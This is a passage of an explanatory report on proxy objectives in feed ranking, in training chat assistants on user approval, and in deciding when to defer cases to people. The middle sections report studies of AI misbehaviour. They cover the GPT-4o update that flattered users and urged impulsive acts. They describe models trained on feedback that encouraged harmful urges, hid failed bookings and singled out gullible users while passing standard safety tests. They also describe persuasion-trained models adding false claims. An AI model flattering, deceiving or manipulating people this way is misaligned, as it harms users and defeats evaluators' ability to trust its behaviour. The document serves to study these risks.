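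Companies therefore look for a surrogate, a quick measure that predicts the slow one. Pinterest, for example, asks users whether what they see is inspiring and personally relevant. Companies need to check surrogates against long experiments, because picking the winners of many short tests exaggerates their benefits. If a company tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, and chance gives the results a standard deviation of 0.1%, the best change will appear to raise the measure by about 0.32%. A feed that picks the best of 1,000 posts using noisy scores overrates its top post for the same reason. Analysts can correct for this by choosing the winner with half of the data and measuring its effect with the other half.

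Even perfect retention data would not show whether users are better off, since people may keep returning to a feed that gives them no overall benefit, as in the chips model. Measuring effects on well-being directly is hard because ranking changes rarely move it much. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people in 2018 found no difference in general well-being between users who had the "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group kept off it for six months. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that narrower aims work better. A company can far more easily reduce the unwanted messages teenagers get from strangers, and ask teenagers whether it has, than raise their general well-being.

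### Giving users the controls

Controls such as "block this topic" let people state a preference without waiting for a survey, but most people never use them. On most platforms at the workshop, fewer than 10% of users used any control other than following an account. In 2022, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed.

Low use of controls does not prove that people are content with the defaults. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the numbers by default and let people restore them, 35% left them hidden. People had the same choice both times, so the default mattered far more than any preference they held strongly enough to act on. Meta's own research found that young users seldom changed their settings and were overwhelmed by the notification settings. Prompting people or putting a control on every post can help, and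 one platform raised participation as much as tenfold this way.

A control that few people use can still improve the feed for everyone if the company learns from it. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and added its predictions to the ranking. Survey answers on whether posts were worth people's time improved by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. People also abuse these controls by reporting or blocking opponents to reduce their reach. Platforms respond by capping how much the signals count, or by giving less weight to users who abuse them.

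Some services go further and let people choose the algorithm itself. Graze and SkyFeed are tools for building Bluesky feeds with a choice of sorting rules and filters. Graze has a marketplace where people can use feeds made by others, which takes much less effort than designing their own. Staff at the workshop also suggested that users could describe what they want to an AI assistant in ordinary language, but doubted that people who don't click a button would write out a request.

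### Objections and replies

Companies worry most about losing revenue, and in some cases the evidence supports them. People spent less time on Facebook when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, and six weeks was too short to show whether they would have returned to their earlier use. YouTube, by contrast, made up its losses from removing clickbait within months. A company should therefore expect to gain from removing posts that disappoint people and to lose something, perhaps permanently, from removing hostile posts that hold their attention. How much that loss matters depends on the business. Services that earn part of their revenue from subscriptions have more reason to care whether people think their time was well spent. The Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that companies often tie staff bonuses to engagement, which discourages such changes even where the company as a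 whole could afford them.

A second objection is that a company should not decide what is good for its users. But any ranking puts some posts above others, and a weight of 15 on comments is as much the company's decision as a penalty for insults. Surveys can disguise the company's decision because users supply the answers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well have been right, but users could have judged the policy better if Facebook had stated it openly.

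Critics of surveys also doubt that the people who answer represent everyone else. Surveying a random sample of users avoids engagement data's bias towards the most active people, but a platform can't make everyone in the sample reply. Giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom reply corrects for known differences such as age. It doesn't help if the people who skip the survey want a different feed from those in the same group who answer. Even if everyone answered honestly, the resulting feed could still be one-sided, as the audit of Twitter suggested for politics.

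The hardest objection to answer is that any new measure will become a target, and Community Notes already shows signs of this. The Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a conspiracy account, Shadow of Ezra, that asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note, which had been on display, lost its helpful status after about a day. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this account and another. The formula should discount votes from a single side, but it protects less well against a crowd whose past ratings make its members look as if they come from different sides.

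Random surveys are harder to manipulate, because an author cannot choose who gets the question. Using several measures with different weaknesses also makes it harder to game them all. Neither defence helps if the company itself does the optimising. X trained its AI note writer on records of which notes people had found helpful, and Miller and colleagues judge it mainly by how many of its notes people find helpful. But a persuasive note can win approval even if it is wrong. An outside study published in 2024 found that 97% of a sample of human-written notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Repeating that check on AI-written notes would show whether raters' approval still tracks accuracy now that software is trained to win it.

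## Training chat assistants on user approval

Developers of chat assistants also need a measurable target, and they often use approval, shown by a rater's choice between two answers, a user's thumbs-up or a return visit. The developers want good answers, but people also approve of answers that agree with them.

### How ratings shape a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then on examples of ideal answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, which learns from raters' choices. The usual formula linking rewards to choices is

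chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is an answer's reward. Suppose that two answers are equally accurate, but raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. The formula then gives the agreeable answer an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Four raters in ten preferred the other answer, yet a system that always picks the higher reward will agree with the user every time.

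Approval is a proxy because raters may not know the right answer, and they usually judge a response before seeing the consequences of following it. Training on approval can therefore lead to flattery and excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without improving the answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

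In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

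An invented example shows how changes can pass separate tests and fail together. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If OpenAI adds thumbs-up ratings with a weight of 0.5, the frank answer still scores higher, by 1.10 to 1.05. If OpenAI instead makes only a second change, which adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score, the frank answer is ahead by 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer is ahead by 1.15 to 1.10.

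Before the launch, the model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. A small group of users who tried it in a live experiment also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the launch evaluations measured it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the model because users seemed to like it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

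The live experiment was poorly suited to catching the problem. In experiments of this kind, OpenAI tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. The company had just trained the model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could not serve as an independent measure, and flattery could plausibly improve the results on the other two.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

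OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, including those of deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That measure should be closer to the aim, although someone may be satisfied for years with an adviser who always takes their side. Neither account gives figures, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up signal.

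### Training on simulated users

Researchers can isolate the effect of a feedback signal by training a model on nothing else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played all the users and gave the ratings. The team repeatedly collected conversations, labelled them thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and retrained the model, using about 128,000 different opening situations in four settings:

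| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A user who tried it and had a good experience | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

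Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users exploitable, describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and encouraged only them in harmful behaviour. The objective rewards this targeting because, in an idealised version, giving everyone sound advice pleases 98% of users and giving everyone harmful encouragement pleases 2%, while tailoring the answer to each user pleases them all. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

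Such targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing none. A standard test may include no vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original model on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

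The experiment shows what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how often real people give such feedback. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve of harmful answers, and they concede that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic. The 2% result makes the study more relevant to real services, because it shows that the problem can arise even when only a small minority of users reward bad advice.

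### Competing for an audience

A company may also train a model to write for an audience instead of advising one person. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two messages. The models were then trained on the winning messages. A second method also trained them to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

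GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harms. The second method gave these results:

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
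| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content rose in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, while the article said at least 78.

The paper's 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also reports a 6.3% increase in "sales" alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that increased sales by 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. "Sales" here means wins above an even split, not purchases.

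Only one comparison of persuasiveness used real people, who judged Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests that training also made Llama more persuasive to real people, at least in sales. It does not show that the false claims caused the gain, and Llama's social media posts became more popular with the simulated audience even though they contained less disinformation.

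### How flattery affects real people

The best evidence about human users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts, including 2,000 from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided against the user, the models endorsed the user's behaviour 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of actions that involved, for example, deception, irresponsibility or self-harm.

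The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed their side, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The effects of flattery, in points on seven-point scales, were:

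| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

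People therefore gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. A developer who compared these two kinds of assistant by user ratings, or by whether users intended to return, would choose the flattering one.

Simple remedies seem unlikely to help. A neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the effects on people's judgement, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

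The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. The effects could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The study also measured intentions after a single session, which may differ from what people later do.

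### Measuring flattery in a model

Developers can test for sycophancy before a launch with several benchmarks. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three approaches. The first disputes the model's answer and records whether the model changes it. The second gives the user's background and beliefs, then asks which side of an argument the model supports. The third, the ELEPHANT benchmark, checks ordinary advice for flattery, such as comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. It also presents each side of a moral conflict separately to see whether the model supports whoever is asking. Models supported whoever was asking in 48% of cases, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

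Conclusions about sycophancy can depend on how it is measured. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that how often a model changes its answer depends on both how much a user's opinion moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers. One model gives its answer a probability of 55%, and the user's objection lowers this to 45%, so the model switches. In another model, the probability falls from 90% to 60%, so it keeps its answer. The objection moved the second model three times as far, but only the first counts as sycophantic by this measure. Training on ratings often changes how firmly models hold their answers, which may be one reason studies disagree about whether it causes sycophancy.

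A low score on one benchmark is therefore weak reassurance. A developer should report results for factual disputes, opinions and personal advice separately. It should also count cases where the model changes a wrong answer after a valid correction, because otherwise a model that never changed its answers would look ideal.

### Predicting whether users will return

Some developers also evaluate assistants on engagement. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) describes a system that Meta researchers use to decide which versions of an unnamed assistant to test in a live experiment. OpenAI's stated goal for ChatGPT in 2025 was to help people explore ideas and make decisions, but the company also looked at usage patterns in its live experiments.

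The Meta system forecasts how a candidate assistant would affect engagement in a seven-day live experiment. A model first scores the candidate's answers to 4,832 fixed test cases by estimating whether a user would start a new session within six hours. A formula then combines the difference between the candidate's and the current assistant's scores with three other pieces of information, including whether the candidate belongs to a more capable class of model.

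The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula. Engagement changed significantly in 68 comparisons. The system predicted a change in 75, and was right about 58 of them. The paper summarises this with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed changes:

F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

The return model's score alone achieved 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times, while the full system never did. All 31 mistakes were in comparisons between models of different capability. When capability was the same, the full system achieved 66.7% and the return model's score alone 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper acknowledges that most of the decisions Meta uses the system for are between models of the same capability.

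Other developers could copy several of the study's precautions. The researchers made every prediction before its experiment began, and the system makes no prediction when its estimate is too uncertain. They report predictions in the wrong direction separately from other errors, and disclose that they chose some of the analysis after seeing the outcomes. They also state that engagement is not the same as user welfare, because a user's return within six hours may mean that the assistant was useful or that it was not. They would base launch decisions on live experiments and human review, not on the forecast.

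This restriction helps, but the proxy still influences which versions are tested before the launch decision. If a team has 50 versions of an assistant and tests only the three with the highest forecasts, it discards the other 47 without a live test. The live experiments in the study also measure engagement. Since flattery made Cheng and colleagues' participants more likely to say they would return, a perfectly accurate forecast of engagement could still favour a sycophantic assistant. A team could reduce this risk by measuring sycophancy in all 50 versions before ranking them, and by sending a few low-ranked versions to human reviewers.

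### Why approval is still useful

User ratings still have some value. OpenAI observes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and users notice failures that a developer's tests miss. Agreeing with users is also often the right response, since many of them are correct.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human ratings, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest preferences for validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. These findings count against the view that training on human ratings always produces flattery, although even a small average preference can matter once training optimises for it.

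Approval is likely to be most reliable when users can soon check the result, as with a recipe or a piece of code. It is less reliable for advice about a quarrel, where the user may never hear the other side. A developer can give ratings on such subjects less weight, or ask for ratings later. For example, a traveller who rates a booking assistant after the trip will know whether the ticket it booked was real.

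A thumbs-down can reflect a problem other than the assistant's answer. In Williams and colleagues' booking setting, users tended to give one when the assistant honestly admitted that the booking had failed. Using every thumbs-down as a penalty will train the assistant to hide the failure. A developer who instead sends a sample of these conversations to reviewers can repair the booking tool.

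## Deciding which cases go to the person and which to the machine

The model will get some cases wrong, however well a designer chooses the objective. Passing a case to a person helps only if the person is more likely to get it right. Before writing a deferral rule, the designer should therefore find out whether the people involved have any information the model lacks.

### Testing whether the person adds information

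A person can be less accurate than a model and still have useful information, so comparing accuracy is not enough. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome that depends on a recorded number and on something only the expert can observe. The expert notes roughly whether each is high or low. The algorithm uses the recorded number precisely but has no data on the other factor. The algorithm may well be more accurate, but the expert's opinion still contains information that no algorithm could get from the record.

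Their test checks for that information by comparing pairs of cases with identical records. Suppose two patients look the same on paper, and a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the record, the choice between them is effectively random, and the admitted patient is no more likely than the other to have needed care. In statistical terms, the decision Ŷ is independent of the outcome Y given the record X.

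To check this, an analyst collects many such pairs, swaps the two decisions in each pair with a probability of one half, and counts the errors in the shuffled data. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled decisions had fewer errors than the doctors' actual decisions, breaking ties at random. If they rarely did, the doctors were using information outside the record.

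Alur and colleagues applied the test to real decisions about 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood pressure, pulse and other recorded characteristics. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was back in hospital within 30 days.

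| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were correct | Share of patients needing care who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

By accuracy alone, the score beats the doctors at all three thresholds. (The most accurate threshold would also send home 27% of the patients who needed care, so accuracy is a poor proxy for the aim here.)

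The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Most pairs were uninformative because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Among the 100 closest pairs, six differed in both, and the doctor had admitted the right patient in five of those. Six coin tosses would all be right with probability 1/64, and exactly five would be right with probability 6/64. Counting half of the ties, coin tosses would do better than the doctors 4/64 of the time, or about 6%, so this is weak evidence that the doctors beat chance. With 1,000 pairs, 44 were informative and the doctors were right in 42, which is almost impossible by luck.

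So no model trained only on the score's nine inputs could capture everything the doctors knew. For example, they may have known whether a patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. A hospital that added medication to the model's inputs would have to run the test again.

The test needs cases with nearly identical records, which are scarce when a record has hundreds of fields. It does not account for decisions that change the outcome. It also pools all the doctors, so it can't show which of them have the extra knowledge, and it doesn't show how to use that knowledge.

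### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

The hospital researchers could see outcomes for both admitted and discharged patients. In many other settings, the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. For example, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the data contain outcomes, or labels, only for the people whom earlier decision-makers selected.

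Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with this problem in a 2018 study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They had records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those missed a court date. The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

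Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date. These are observed outcomes, so missing data can't explain the judges' leniency towards this group.

Missing data matter when the model would release someone whom a judge jailed. Suppose two defendants have the same record, but one told the judge he was about to leave the country. The judge jails him and releases the other. A model trained on the released defendant will rate both as safe.

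The researchers used the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants:

| | Released | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 15 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails the 10 it rates riskiest | 80 | 9 |

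If six of the ten defendants whom the model would jail missed their court dates, the model does better than the strict judge at the same release rate. Their outcomes are known because the model only jails people whom the lenient judge had released. In the real data, this method suggested that the stricter judges could have prevented as many missed dates by jailing only about half as many additional people.

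The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model ranked all defendants and released the safest. Judges had jailed some of these people, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. Crime, which here mainly means missing a court date, fell by up to 24.7% with the jailing rate unchanged. That would cut missed dates from about 112 to 84 per 1,000 defendants. Alternatively, jailing could fall by up to 41.9% without changing the crime rate, which would cut the number in jail from about 264 to 153 per 1,000 defendants.

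Even if these predictions were perfect, the judges might have had other goals. A judge may care more about violence than missed court dates, or may want to avoid jailing a parent who has nobody else to look after the children. An algorithm judged only on the outcome it predicts will look better than a person who is balancing that outcome against others. The study calls this omitted-payoff bias.

The researchers checked the other aims they could measure. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains remained when the researchers required the algorithm to reduce racial disparities in jailing. They could not check aims that nobody had recorded. Measures of new crime also depend on arrests, so they have the flaws that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe. This objection applies less to missed court dates.

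The evidence that judges make avoidable errors is strong, because some of it comes from the method that doesn't require guessing outcomes. How much the model would improve decisions is less certain, because no judge used it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*). When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of the overrides were no better than random. The other judges did better, so whether a judge should have the last word depends partly on the judge.

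### The deferral rule

If people are better at some cases and the model at others, a designer can try to send each case to whichever is more likely to get it right. Asking a person also has a cost, c, so the rule is to pass on a case with data x if

P(person is right | x) − c > P(machine is right | x)

The cost, c, has to be in the same units as the benefit. If a correct decision is worth £50 and a person's time costs £5 per case, c is 0.1. A case on which the person is 80% likely to be right and the machine 60% should then go to the person, since 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is more than 0.6. If the person's time costs £15 per case, c is 0.3 and the case should stay with the machine, since 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6.

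In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) derive the best rule for when staff can handle only a fixed share of cases. The system ranks cases by how much asking a person would reduce the expected error, then passes them on from the top of the list until it reaches the limit. It stops earlier if asking a person would no longer reduce the expected error, even if staff could handle more cases.

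The usual shortcut, sending the person the cases where the model is least confident, ignores how well the person would do. A blurred scan may be as hard for the doctor to read as for the software to classify, and sending it on wastes time the doctor could have spent on a clearer scan of a rare disease. A second approach is to train another model to predict the person's errors, then compare the person's chance of being right with the classifier's. A third is to train the classifier together with the rule that decides when to defer to the person.

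### Why train the classifier and the rule together

A classifier trained alone is optimised for all cases, including those it will later hand over to a person. If it can't learn to handle them all well, some of that training is wasted. Suppose there are two types of case, with 500 of each. A person gets 95% of type 1 right and 60% of type 2. The designer can train a generalist model, which gets 80% of both types right, or a specialist, which gets 60% of type 1 and 90% of type 2.

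| Model | Correct when it works alone | Correct when the person takes type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 400 + 400 = 800 | 475 + 400 = 875 |
| Specialist | 300 + 450 = 750 | 475 + 450 = 925 |

Ordinary training would choose the generalist, although the specialist makes the better partner. Madras and colleagues proposed an objective in 2018 that can find the specialist. As Pugnana and colleagues present it, the training loss for each case is

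(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × person's loss

where s is 1 if the system passes on the case and 0 if it doesn't. Once the system routes type 1 to the person, the machine's mistakes on type 1 no longer count, and training concentrates on type 2.

In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag developed a method that treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, build on it with a loss of this form:

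loss = −log p(correct answer) − log p(defer), with the second term counted only if the person was right

Training therefore raises the probability of deferring on the kinds of case that people get right. Suppose that for some kind of case the most likely answer is correct 60% of the time and the person is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to these chances. The chances for all the possible answers add up to 1, and deferral adds 0.8, so the model assigns a probability of 0.6/1.8 = 0.33 to its best answer and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 to deferral. Deferral has the higher probability, so the case goes to the person, as the rule requires when there is no penalty for asking.

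Training the classifier and the rule together has drawbacks. It requires records of what the person would have decided, and a specialised model does worse than a generalist when the person is away. Pugnana and colleagues also report that deferral methods often underfit, meaning they fail to learn patterns in the data. If a model is powerful enough to learn both types of case well, specialising gains little, and a designer can keep the existing classifier and train only the rule.

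### How accurate the routing has to be

In an invented example, a service has 1,000 cases. On the 700 easy ones, the machine is right 95% of the time and a person 90%. On the 300 hard ones, the machine is right 60% of the time and a person 80%. Routing every easy case to the machine and every hard case to the person gives 665 + 240 = 905 correct decisions. But the rule has to guess which cases are hard. If it misroutes 20% of each group, the results are

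easy: 560 × 0.95 + 140 × 0.90 = 658

hard: 240 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.60 = 228

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Cases the person handles |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 845 | 0 |
| Person alone | 870 | 1,000 |
| Perfect split | 905 | 300 |
| Split with 20% misrouted | 886 | 380 |
| Split with 37% misrouted | 870 | 448 |

The perfect split achieves complementarity because it makes more correct decisions than either the machine or the person alone. Misrouting every case would lose 95 correct decisions, 35 from the easy cases and 60 from the hard ones. The perfect split gets 35 more decisions right than the person alone, so that advantage disappears when about 37% of cases (35/95) are misrouted. Even then, the split takes less than half as much of the person's time as having them decide every case, which may be reason enough to keep it.

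Giving a hard case to the machine loses 0.20 correct decisions on average, while giving an easy case to the person loses 0.05 plus the cost of their time. When staff time is cheap and it is unclear whether a case is hard or easy, the rule should favour sending it to the person.

A designer can't reliably compare the person and the machine using cases that only one of them decided. Once the machine handles the easy cases alone, nobody finds out if it has become worse at them. Sending a small random sample of cases to both would keep the comparison up to date.

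### When there are too few staff

Suppose the person in this example can handle only 150 of the hard cases. The machine decides the other 150, and the total falls from 905 to 875. If the person can handle only 125, the split does no better than having a person decide every case, although a service that short of staff couldn't do that.

A limit on the average share of cases sent to people can still leave them overloaded at busy times. If a ward sends 10% of its scans to a radiologist, but most of the difficult ones arrive on Saturday night, the rule will send more scans that night than the radiologist can read, even though it stays within its weekly limit. A designer can raise the threshold for deferral as the queue grows, so that only the cases likely to benefit most from the radiologist's review are sent.

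### When people differ and data on them are scarce

In the example, the person has a single known accuracy, but real staff differ, as the judges who overrode the bail algorithm did. Measuring each person's accuracy takes many cases. If someone gets 16 of 20 hard cases right, their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 60% to nearly 100%. At the bottom of that range, they are no better than the machine. After 400 cases, the uncertainty is about four percentage points either way, but few people will have 400 recorded decisions on each type of case.

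Ramgolam and colleagues built a system that learns from many experts at once. It uses a few of an expert's past decisions to predict which other cases that expert would get right, then adds these predictions to its training data. It can then adapt to a new expert from a small sample of their decisions. On a standard set of photographs in ten categories, with 100 labelled examples per expert, the system reached about 89% accuracy, compared with 76% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts.

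All ten experts were simulated. Each was perfect on some categories and always wrong on the rest, which makes a person's weaknesses much easier to learn than they would be in practice. The researchers also chose a weak classifier on purpose, because a strong one would have left little for the experts to add. The results varied greatly with the experts' knowledge:

| Categories each expert knew, out of ten | Change in accuracy, rule adapted to each expert | Change in accuracy, one rule for all experts |
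|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6 points | −11.8 points |
| 5 | +4.9 points | −3.8 points |
| 8 | +12.7 points | +9.3 points |

The changes are relative to the classifier working alone. A perfect deferral rule could never do worse than that, since never deferring would give the same result. The losses in the table show that these rules deferred to weak experts too often, and that a single rule for everyone deferred too often even to moderately good experts. A team with little data on its staff should check that deferral beats the classifier alone before using it.

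*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) matches each new user to one of several profiles of typical mistakes, using labels from real and simulated annotators. But it combines the person's and the machine's judgements on a case instead of handing the case to one of them.

### When the routing changes the person

The calculation also assumes that people do equally well whichever cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with real participants in *Too Much of the Same*. They suspected that deferral would give people unbalanced sets of cases, because models tend to have low confidence on the kinds of cases that were rare in their training data.

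The researchers first ran three deferral methods on existing datasets. In a set of chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training scans showed a collapsed lung. When the methods sent about 10% of all scans to the radiologist, these included 38% to 48% of the scans with a collapsed lung. If the test scans had the same mix as the training scans, 12% to 15% of the scans sent to the radiologist would show a collapsed lung, a more balanced mix than in the full set. The deferred cases were more lopsided when the researchers removed most examples of a common class from the training data. In a set of galaxy images, up to 91% of the deferred cases then came from that class.

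The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the 226 who stayed focused. Each person sorted 150 deferred galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some saw equal numbers of both, and others saw 90% of one kind. The participants were not astronomers, but the task doesn't need expertise.

People did worse on whichever kind was more common. They recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when the set was balanced, but 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were. Average accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and about 65% with the lopsided ones. (The overall effect of the mix was not statistically significant in the researchers' model, which separated the two kinds of galaxy, but the opposite effects on the two kinds were very clear.)

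This differs from airport screening, where people tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. In an exploratory analysis of the lopsided sets, people who changed their answer after a longer run were more often wrong. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because accuracy stayed steady throughout.

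If the person's accuracy on hard cases in the routing example fell from 80% to 70%, the perfect split would give 875 correct decisions instead of 905. If it fell below about 68%, a person deciding every case would do better than the split. The study doesn't show how large the fall would be for radiologists, who know how common a disease is and often learn what happened to the patient. An earlier study by Hemmer and colleagues found that people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases that software had deferred to them than on random ones.

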